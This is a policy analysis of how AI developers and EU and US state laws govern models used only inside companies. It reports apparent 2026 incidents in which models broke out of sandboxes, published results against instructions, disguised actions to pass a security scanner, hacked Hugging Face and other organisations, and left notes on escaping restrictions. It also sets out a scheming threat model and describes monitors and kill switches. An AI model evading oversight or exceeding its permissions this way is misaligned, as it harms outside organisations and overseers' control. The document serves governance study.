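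Publishing full details of a company's defences would help thieves, so some secrecy is reasonable. An independent expert could still examine the defences in private and publish only the security level reached. Without such a check, a company could claim to have moved from SL2 to SL3, and nobody outside could verify it.

### Models that stay inside the company

All three frameworks cover internal use in some way, but they differ on when the company must examine the model and what it must do before employees start relying on it.

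| Company | When it assesses a model used internally | What it asks for research models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When an internal agent is substantially more capable than earlier ones | High-standard security at the High level, and safeguards during development at Critical |
| Google | Various checks during development, but the full assessment is due only before the first outside release | Approval and a safety case before high-risk internal use |
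| Anthropic | In regular risk reports, with updates for important internal models | Monitoring, alignment tests and risk reports |

OpenAI's framework applies its tests to important agents even when only employees use them. But a High rating in AI research does not trigger the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating in cybersecurity requires before large-scale internal use. This omission is strange, because a research model works on the systems that will produce and test the next model.

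Such a model could do serious damage without copying its weights or attacking anyone. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how it might alter some numbers, hide an inconvenient result or lead researchers towards a dead end. People would find this hard to catch, because in research nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The model might do this without malice, for example because it had concluded that it could finish its assigned work only if nobody interrupted or changed it. If it also helped to test its successor, it could pass the problem on to that model. Security against theft would not prevent this, because the company has given the model access to the code.

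OpenAI's cybersecurity rules partly fill the gap. Its recent leading models have been rated at least High in cybersecurity, so they need safeguards against misalignment whatever their research rating. But those safeguards are meant to prevent cyberattacks, and an argument that a model could not break into a power company's network is weak evidence about whether it would falsify an experiment. ailabwatch wanted a High rating in research to require the same safeguards directly. OpenAI also doesn't define how much internal use counts as "large-scale".

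OpenAI has since extended its monitoring well beyond what the framework requires. From August 2026 it monitored every use of Astra with tools, and its November account of how it manages risk calls for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. These practices address part of the criticism, but OpenAI can change them more easily than it can change the framework. Its September training guidelines do not cover internal deployment.

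Google's rules are stronger here because they require it to approve a safety case before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. But Google can apply this requirement only if it knows the model has reached a research threshold. Suppose it finishes a model in January, begins using it for research in February and plans to release it in June. The full assessment is due before the release, so Google could complete the assessment in May, after three months of high-risk use.

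Google has ways to find out sooner. After the later stages of training, it checks versions of a model for large gains in ability, and it can use evidence of how fast its own research is moving to judge whether it is near a threshold. It must also periodically assess the risks of internal use once a model is good enough at evading basic oversight. These checks make a long delay less likely, but a fixed requirement to finish the full assessment before high-risk internal use would remove the gap.

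None of this deals with employees who misuse a model. OpenAI requires its safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and Google takes the same approach to models that could help with weapons or hacking. Researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's refusals, because they need to test what the model can do. Transformer warns that an insider could use such a version to plan a major cyberattack, or could direct a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government. Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, but does not promise to meet that standard if other companies don't.

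Anthropic's rules for internal models mainly concern reporting. Under version 3.0 of its policy, as thezvi describes it, the company had to update its risk report when it released a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model called for an update. Anthropic revised these rules in May 2026. thezvi objects that version 3.0 contained no fixed check that a model had to pass before release, though senior executives, the board and the trust could veto major advances. The 30 days began only when Anthropic recognised that it had such a model. If the model had already doubled the pace of research, the company could make as much progress before the update was due as it previously made in two months.

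## What counts as internal deployment, and what happened inside companies in 2026

Anthropic's 30-day deadline, Google's safety case and OpenAI's limits on large-scale internal use all depend on the company knowing when internal use begins, which is often unclear. A model may run code on the company's computers long before any employee uses it for work, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

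Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They apply the term mainly to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because small, specialised models are unlikely to cause severe harm. They make an exception for models that monitor other models, presumably because a poor monitor could let a dangerous model act unnoticed. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives a similar definition but calls internal deployment an umbrella term, which is fair because it covers several different situations.

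### Hard cases

An AI agent that employees use to write code or run experiments is the clearest case of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues also count AI systems as possible users of an internal model, and allow that they could be its only users. This matters when a company uses a model solely to train other models, because that model might never answer a question from a person. If only people counted as users, a company that automated all its research would no longer count as deploying AI internally.

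Contractors' access usually counts as internal too, because they work for the developer and the developer can cut it off. When Stix and colleagues describe a model that the whole company can use, they include contractors, depending on the contractors' contracts and confidentiality agreements.

Outside testers are harder to classify. The word "exclusively" seems to rule them out, yet Stix and colleagues list government partners and outside safety testers among the groups that may have privileged access to an internal model. If a single outside tester made a deployment external, companies would have a reason to keep testers away, but if testers never counted, a company could supply hundreds of business partners and call them all testers. A sensible way to separate the two is by purpose, since a tester examines the model for the developer and a partner uses it for its own work. By this distinction,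 the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were external users, although the public had no access.

In a safety evaluation, employees run a model to find out what it can do. The phrase "access and/or usage" is broad enough to include this, but a company could reasonably call it testing rather than deployment, because nobody relies on the model's answers for other work.

Training is the hardest case to classify. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the company adjusts it to favour whatever succeeded. If the tasks involve programming, the model runs code on real computers. It can already do damage at this stage, but the definition probably leaves it out because the company has not made it available to anyone.

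The stages OpenAI described in November 2026 settle both cases. OpenAI counts training and testing as research. Internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment begins when people outside the company can use it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article, reports that a model's access can expand greatly once it is deployed internally, because OpenAI's staff can then give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems.

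Google's framework requires a safety case only for "high-risk internal deployment", such as automating AI research. Google might let staff use a model that has reached a research threshold to write emails without a safety case, whereas OpenAI would treat both uses as internal deployment. Google's approach saves effort on harmless uses, but the company has to know what employees are doing with the model, and that can change from writing emails to running experiments within an afternoon.

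Both approaches are difficult to apply to a model that keeps changing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal systems may change faster than public ones, because no customers are waiting for a stable version. Some companies may also let employees retrain a model for their own purposes, and Stix and colleagues warn that the resulting variants are hard to track. A review of the version staff used in January may reveal little about the one they use in March.

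### What sets internal use apart

Employees often have a model long before customers do. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Some developers may skip the release altogether. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so it probably won't release any earlier model.

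Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. For example, researchers use versions without refusals for testing. Safeguards can make a model less useful, and a company has less to lose from a rude or careless answer to an employee than from one to a customer. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to have less incentive to make internal models safe. They also note that employees may be able to change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. An employee who can do this could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest.

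The greatest difference may be what the model can affect. A customer's AI agent might edit the customer's files, while an agent inside an AI company might have access to the code that trains the next model, the computers that run the training, and the systems meant to monitor the agent itself. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could only speculate about such permissions, because companies published almost nothing about them. More is known now. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

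People outside a company see very little of how it uses its models internally. Anyone can test a public model, and many customers will complain if it behaves badly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Besides research, a company might use an internal model to analyse its customers' private data or to make its products harder to stop using, and customers would have no way to know.

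### Routes to harm without a release

A company can cause serious harm with a model that it never releases and nobody steals. Stix and colleagues are most worried about losing control of a model that does AI research, and about the power such a model could give its owners. The incidents of 2026 also showed that a model can damage other organisations from inside the company's test systems.

**Loss of control** begins with a company using a model to improve the next one. Stix and colleagues give an example in which the methods for training AI normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI systems doing the research raise this to nine times. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, because nine is three times three. But two ordinary years of threefold gains also multiply to nine, so the company makes two years' progress in one, or an ordinary year's progress every six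 months.

The danger grows if each new model speeds up the work again. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The company produces four generations in 22.5 months (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5), compared with 48 at the old pace. A two-month safety review would fit within each of the first three generations but would take longer than the fourth. The company would then have to delay the next model or start work on it before it understood the last one.

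This is most dangerous if the model is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe a model whose task is to improve AI research. Because it works well, the company gives it more computers and more freedom. Safety reviews and legal checks slow it down. When it finds ways around them, it gets more done, and the training process rewards it for that. After many rounds, the model avoids oversight by habit. This can happen even if the model did not start out hostile, because more resources and less interference are useful for almost any goal.

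Researchers have seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments, but no one knows whether it would persist and grow from one model to the next. The steady halving in the example above is also an assumption, and progress could slow as good ideas become harder to find or chips for experiments run short. Even so, a few fast generations could be enough for the argument to hold if each one inherits the problem and people have less time to notice it.

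**Concentration of power.** A company could become dangerous even if it kept full control of its models. Employees can normally resign, strike or report what they have seen, but a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have far fewer people able to object. Stix and colleagues suggest that a small group, perhaps an executive and a few trusted researchers, could use such a workforce for sophisticated cyberattacks or political persuasion, or even to seize control of a government. Power could also shift without anyone planning it, if governments came to rely on one company's models for essential work.

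Outsiders might get little warning. They can watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, but a company that advances mainly through better methods could do so with the chips it already has. This scenario requires models that are much more capable than those of 2026 and that obey whoever gives them instructions. It is speculative, and none of the incidents below is evidence for it.

**Damage to outsiders.** A model under test can break out of the test and harm people who have nothing to do with the company. This is the only one of the three routes that has already happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to a new aeroplane crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight.

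### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, revealed that the company had temporarily withdrawn its own staff's access to the model because of how it behaved.

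The best-known episode happened during an evaluation. OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, a problem from a public contest, and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and published its method. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem and disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner.

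OpenAI reported no serious harm, but it did lose control of a research result. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Claude found the post while another company was testing the model. The method was for a small public contest, but a model that published a valuable training technique in the same way would give away the kind of knowledge that companies try to protect from thieves.

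OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it had given only limited access and was monitoring the model. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access for staff. The public learned of the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer, and two months after OpenAI celebrated the same model's success in mathematics.

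### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models broke out of the sandbox while trying to solve the test, then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

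According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines Hugging Face uses to process datasets and downloaded four private collections of code between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July. The company reported no effect on its own customers' data. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion, and had disclosed it the week before.

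OpenAI could have acted much earlier. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by 26 May, models under test had reached the internet and an internal team had noticed. That was 46 days before the attack began. Agents had also started using an internal software store to send one another messages, and in early July they caused it to fail. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Once the attack began, there was little time to respond because the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

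Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the many reports that described the models as having gone rogue. OpenAI had told the models to do well on a hacking test and given them the tools to do it, and she thought people were mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy. She is right that the attack doesn't show the models had ambitions of their own. But it was still a failure of control, because OpenAI did not want its models to attack Hugging Face and did not stop them.

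### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, began telling those affected on 27 July and made the findings public on 30 July.

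These were also evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test systems, left a connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the imaginary target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. In the remaining case, a research model that Anthropic never intended to release broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the system as real.

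Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for the model that stopped. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the system was probably real but carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise.

The breaches involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed anything at the time. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

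### OpenAI's September incident

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

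The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI reported no damage to the chatbot's owner or anyone else, but it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

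dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026) lists six other cases that OpenAI disclosed from the previous six months, all during training or evaluation. For example, some agents put files on the internet without permission, and an unreleased model added instructions to its own working notes that resembled an attempt to bypass safeguards. OpenAI said the cases did not mean that such behaviour was frequent. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation has not yet been tested in court.

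### Why the word "deployment" matters

| Incident | Stage | Who was affected | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use, including an evaluation | No serious harm reported | Monitoring during limited use |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Detected suspicious activity eight days after the attack began |
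| Anthropic's breaches | Evaluation | Three organisations, plus systems that ran the package | Reviewed old tests, about three months after the earliest breach |
| OpenAI's September incident | Training | No reported victim | Automated alert within 15 minutes |

Under OpenAI's stages, only the long-running model was clearly in internal deployment, and even that model published its method during an evaluation. The other three incidents belong to the research stage. A rule that applied only once employees started using a model for practical work could therefore miss the attack on Hugging Face, the most damaging of OpenAI's incidents. The definition from Stix and colleagues might cover evaluations, because employees have access to the model, but it would be hard to apply to the September training run.

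OpenAI's framework had this weakness. Below the Critical level, it requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment only before release or large-scale internal use, so it does not require them before an evaluation.

The usual order of safety work also becomes a problem. Companies test a model before release to learn what it can do, often with safeguards turned off, so the model may be least restricted when the company understands it least. Anthropic similarly concluded that test systems increasingly need the same standard of security as its other systems.

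In all of these incidents, the models were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and people could still shut them down, so none was a runaway research loop. In the post that Business Today describes, OpenAI stated that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. The company has an interest in saying so, but METR similarly found that people still directed the research at Anthropic.

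The incidents do support one step in the argument about loss of control, that a persistent model may treat safety barriers as obstacles to its task. Transformer cites a more worrying Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. Nobody has shown that a later model used them. Subtle sabotage of research would be much harder to discover than a break-in at another company, so its absence from the known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

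### Safeguards since the incidents

OpenAI slowed down while it rebuilt its security. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI also paused some work in which models could run code or access the internet, and isolated its research systems more strictly. By November, the company had decided to train its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox, so that engineers can find the gaps first.

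Monitoring now covers much more of what happens before release. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation of its frontier models, as well as staff use of its coding agent, Codex. When OpenAI tested the new system by replaying records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and a different attack might be harder to recognise.

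On 9 November, OpenAI introduced a central off-switch called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. When a monitor or an employee orders a job to stop, Control Room cuts off the model's output for it within 35 seconds. Control Room doesn't depend on the job's own code, which may be faulty or altered by the model. If Control Room fails, models used for frontier research stop working until it is back. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, so safety cases no longer apply only to models close to release.

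Control Room would have solved part of the problem in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the 35 seconds begin only when someone, or an automated monitor, decides to intervene, and much of the difficulty then was that staff did not know whether to intervene. The monitor can now order a stop itself if a case is serious enough, which should help if OpenAI has set that threshold well. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's other software may keep running, and that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the switch.

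Anthropic promised to monitor its test records more closely, improve the tools it uses to investigate them, and check its partners' systems more rigorously. Hamit quotes Anthropic as saying it was treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach to a contractor's mistake, because the developer chooses which models to test and which safeguards to turn off.

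Outsiders will also see more of OpenAI's internal work under agreements the company signed with four organisations in November. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, which published the report by Stix and colleagues, will examine models that may not yet be public, to judge whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

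Most of these measures are meant to keep a model inside its boundaries or detect when it gets out, which is unsurprising after a summer of break-ins. They offer less protection against executives who misuse a model that does exactly what they ask, because neither a sandbox nor an off-switch the executives control would stop them.

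## What current law requires for models used only inside a company

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that sets a level of security for models that can do AI research. California requires large developers to write their own rules for using models internally, follow them, and send the state regular summaries of the risks. New York and Illinois will have similar requirements from 1 January 2027. The EU's law has far larger penalties, but it is unclear whether it applies to a model before release.

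### When the EU's AI Act begins to apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's main law on AI, starts to apply to a product when a company places it on the market or puts it into service. In the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), "placing on the market" means first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface.

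The duties that matter most here fall on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 2(1)(a) applies those duties to companies that place such models on the market, and does not mention putting them into service. A company that gives its researchers an AI agent seems to be putting a system into service for its own use.

The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has this risk. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their hardware against attack.

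Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption therefore covers a training run like the one in which OpenAI's model contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026. It probably also covers tests of a model that nobody uses yet for other work, although the attack on Hugging Face showed how much damage such tests can do.

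### Two readings of internal use

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the exemption ends when employees start using the model. The argument depends on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

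Suppose a developer connects a new model to a coding tool and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. The model is now part of a system, since the European Commission considers that an AI agent will typically count as one, and the developer has put that system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model therefore counts as being on the market, so the duties for models apply even though no customer has access.

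Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also lists the absence of systemic risk as a condition, which excludes the most capable models.

The contrary reading relies on Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models. On this reading, a provider's duties for a model begin only when the model reaches the market. Recital 97 also supports this view because, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it excludes models used before they reach the market solely for "research, development and prototyping". A company that uses a new model only for AI research could argue that this exclusion applies to it. In addition, recitals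 guide how a law is interpreted but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks this exemption is narrow. It compares the exemption with the EU's rules on chemicals, which treat scientific research as controlled, laboratory-scale work that is not aimed at a product. In its view, a model built to study how deception arises in AI would be exempt, but a model that helps to develop the company's next product would not.

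That argument is convincing against a company that relies on Article 2(6), particularly if the company plans to sell the model. It is less convincing against the exclusion in Recital 97, which covers research and development whether or not it is scientific. The two sides would still disagree about whether internal use had already placed the model on the market, and Apollo Research itself calls the question open. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* favours the same reading but cites Apollo's memorandum for much of its argument, so it adds little independent support.

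The definition also limits own use to use "in the Union", so an American company that gave a new model only to its staff in California might fall outside it. Apollo Research suggests that the Act might still apply if employees in the EU used the system's output, such as code that an agent in San Francisco had written. But the provision on output concerns systems, and the company could again argue that it does not trigger the duties for models.

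### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act, or comply in some other way. The code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether the Act covers models used only inside a company.

For models the Code covers, signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. They must re-evaluate the model when certain things change, such as the tools it can use or the computing power behind it. They must also report serious incidents, including major security breaches, even if they never release the model. But each company sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable.

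Under the Code, signatories should state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and dishonest insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

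The Commission may still know little about an internal model. Under Recital 112, a provider should notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. The provider can learn this before training ends. The detailed report on the model's abilities and test results is due only when the provider places the model on the market. Before then, the Commission mainly has the provider's general description of how it manages risk.

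### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later retraining. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law has been in force since January 2026.

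Under this law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore bring in outside testers without triggering the duties that come with release. The law deals separately with internal use, which also does not count as deployment.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased weights. The developer must comply with its framework.

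California therefore requires companies to protect unreleased weights, but lets each company choose how well. A developer that promised SL2 security and delivered it would comply even after its model had automated most of its research. A company now risks a penalty if it ignores a promise in its framework, but it can still weaken the promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

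The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A doubling in the speed of AI research does not meet this definition. Neither does an executive's use of an obedient model to gain political power, unless it leads to one of these incidents.

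The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office. These summaries are confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

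Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It does not have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state could therefore steal a company's best research model, and the company could have no duty under this law to tell California.

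A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This category is the most likely to cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack caused no reported injuries. The developer would be the first to judge whether the models had deceived it and whether the risk had grown.

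The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the new protections, although contractors may work closely with internal models.

### New York and Illinois

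New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, the act covers models used only inside a company, as the consultancy ML Strategies points out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the text of California's law, including the definition of "deploy", the duties on internal use and unreleased weights, and the narrow list of incidents.

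Most of the differences favour the regulator. Companies need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. The company does not have to list its models, so officials will not learn from the statement which ones it is running. The law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it lacks California's whistleblower protections.

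Illinois' governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The state's House had passed it 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use and the security of unreleased model weights, in almost the same words as California's law.

In Illinois, companies must regularly send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois also strengthened companies' internal channels for employees to report concerns.

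Illinois' main innovation is an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit with no equivalent in California or New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Since a company's framework must cover internal use and unreleased weights, the auditor should be able to examine both. But if a company makes a weak commitment and keeps it, the auditor will have no violation to report.

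### How OpenAI turns the law into a document

When a law lets companies write their own rules, its effect depends heavily on what they write. OpenAI has two safety documents. Its Preparedness Framework contains the thresholds for AI research. OpenAI uses the other, the Frontier Governance Framework (in the version available in May 2026), to comply with California's law and to summarise its compliance with the EU's Code.

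The choice of document matters because California penalises a company that breaks its own legal framework. If OpenAI failed to meet the High security standard that the Preparedness Framework requires for a research model, it might not violate that rule, though it could still be liable if it had made misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. California has therefore probably not made all of OpenAI's safety promises legally binding.

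The governance framework does not make automated AI research a trigger for stronger security. It treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control and lists a single set of security measures for all risk levels. These measures resemble the controls in the Preparedness Framework and include rate limits on staff use of unreleased models and screening of employees and contractors. Here too, OpenAI does not identify the strongest attacker the measures should stop.

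OpenAI's risk assessments cover fewer risks from internal use than California's law does. OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, "in some cases", the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight. California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives circumvention as one example. An employee who used an unrestricted model to design a biological weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the model did not circumvent oversight.

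OpenAI could reply that its other policies and its staff screening deal with such an employee, and that the law only requires it to describe its approach. The attorney general, and perhaps the courts, would have to decide whether a partial description is enough. Until one of them does, OpenAI follows its own reading of the law.

### Federal law and the White House accord

As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law on the internal use of frontier models. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the government request a developer's code and weights, but its ban on deploying models without complying with the act would apply only when a model left the developer's custody.

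Federal securities law sometimes leads companies to disclose internal matters. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in documents for a share sale that it had met its research threshold. But securities law exists to protect investors, and a privately owned company with no plans to sell shares to the public could keep the same information private.

The federal government has put more effort into limiting state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remained in force. Pozza, Scott and White note that in mid-2026 the administration was still promoting federal legislation to replace the states' separate rules. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove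 the law's duties on internal use without replacing them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement, and no regulator can penalise a company for ignoring it. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could choose to make the accord's promises binding by copying them into the framework that California requires.

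### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and the federal proposal. It found that internal models could escape oversight because the rules' scope was unclear, because companies checked compliance at fixed points while their models kept changing, and because regulators lacked information. Later laws have given regulators more information but done little about the other two problems.

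California and New York both require companies to review their safeguards when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company that gives a model to 50 of its 1,000 researchers could call this limited use, even if those 50 are training its next model.

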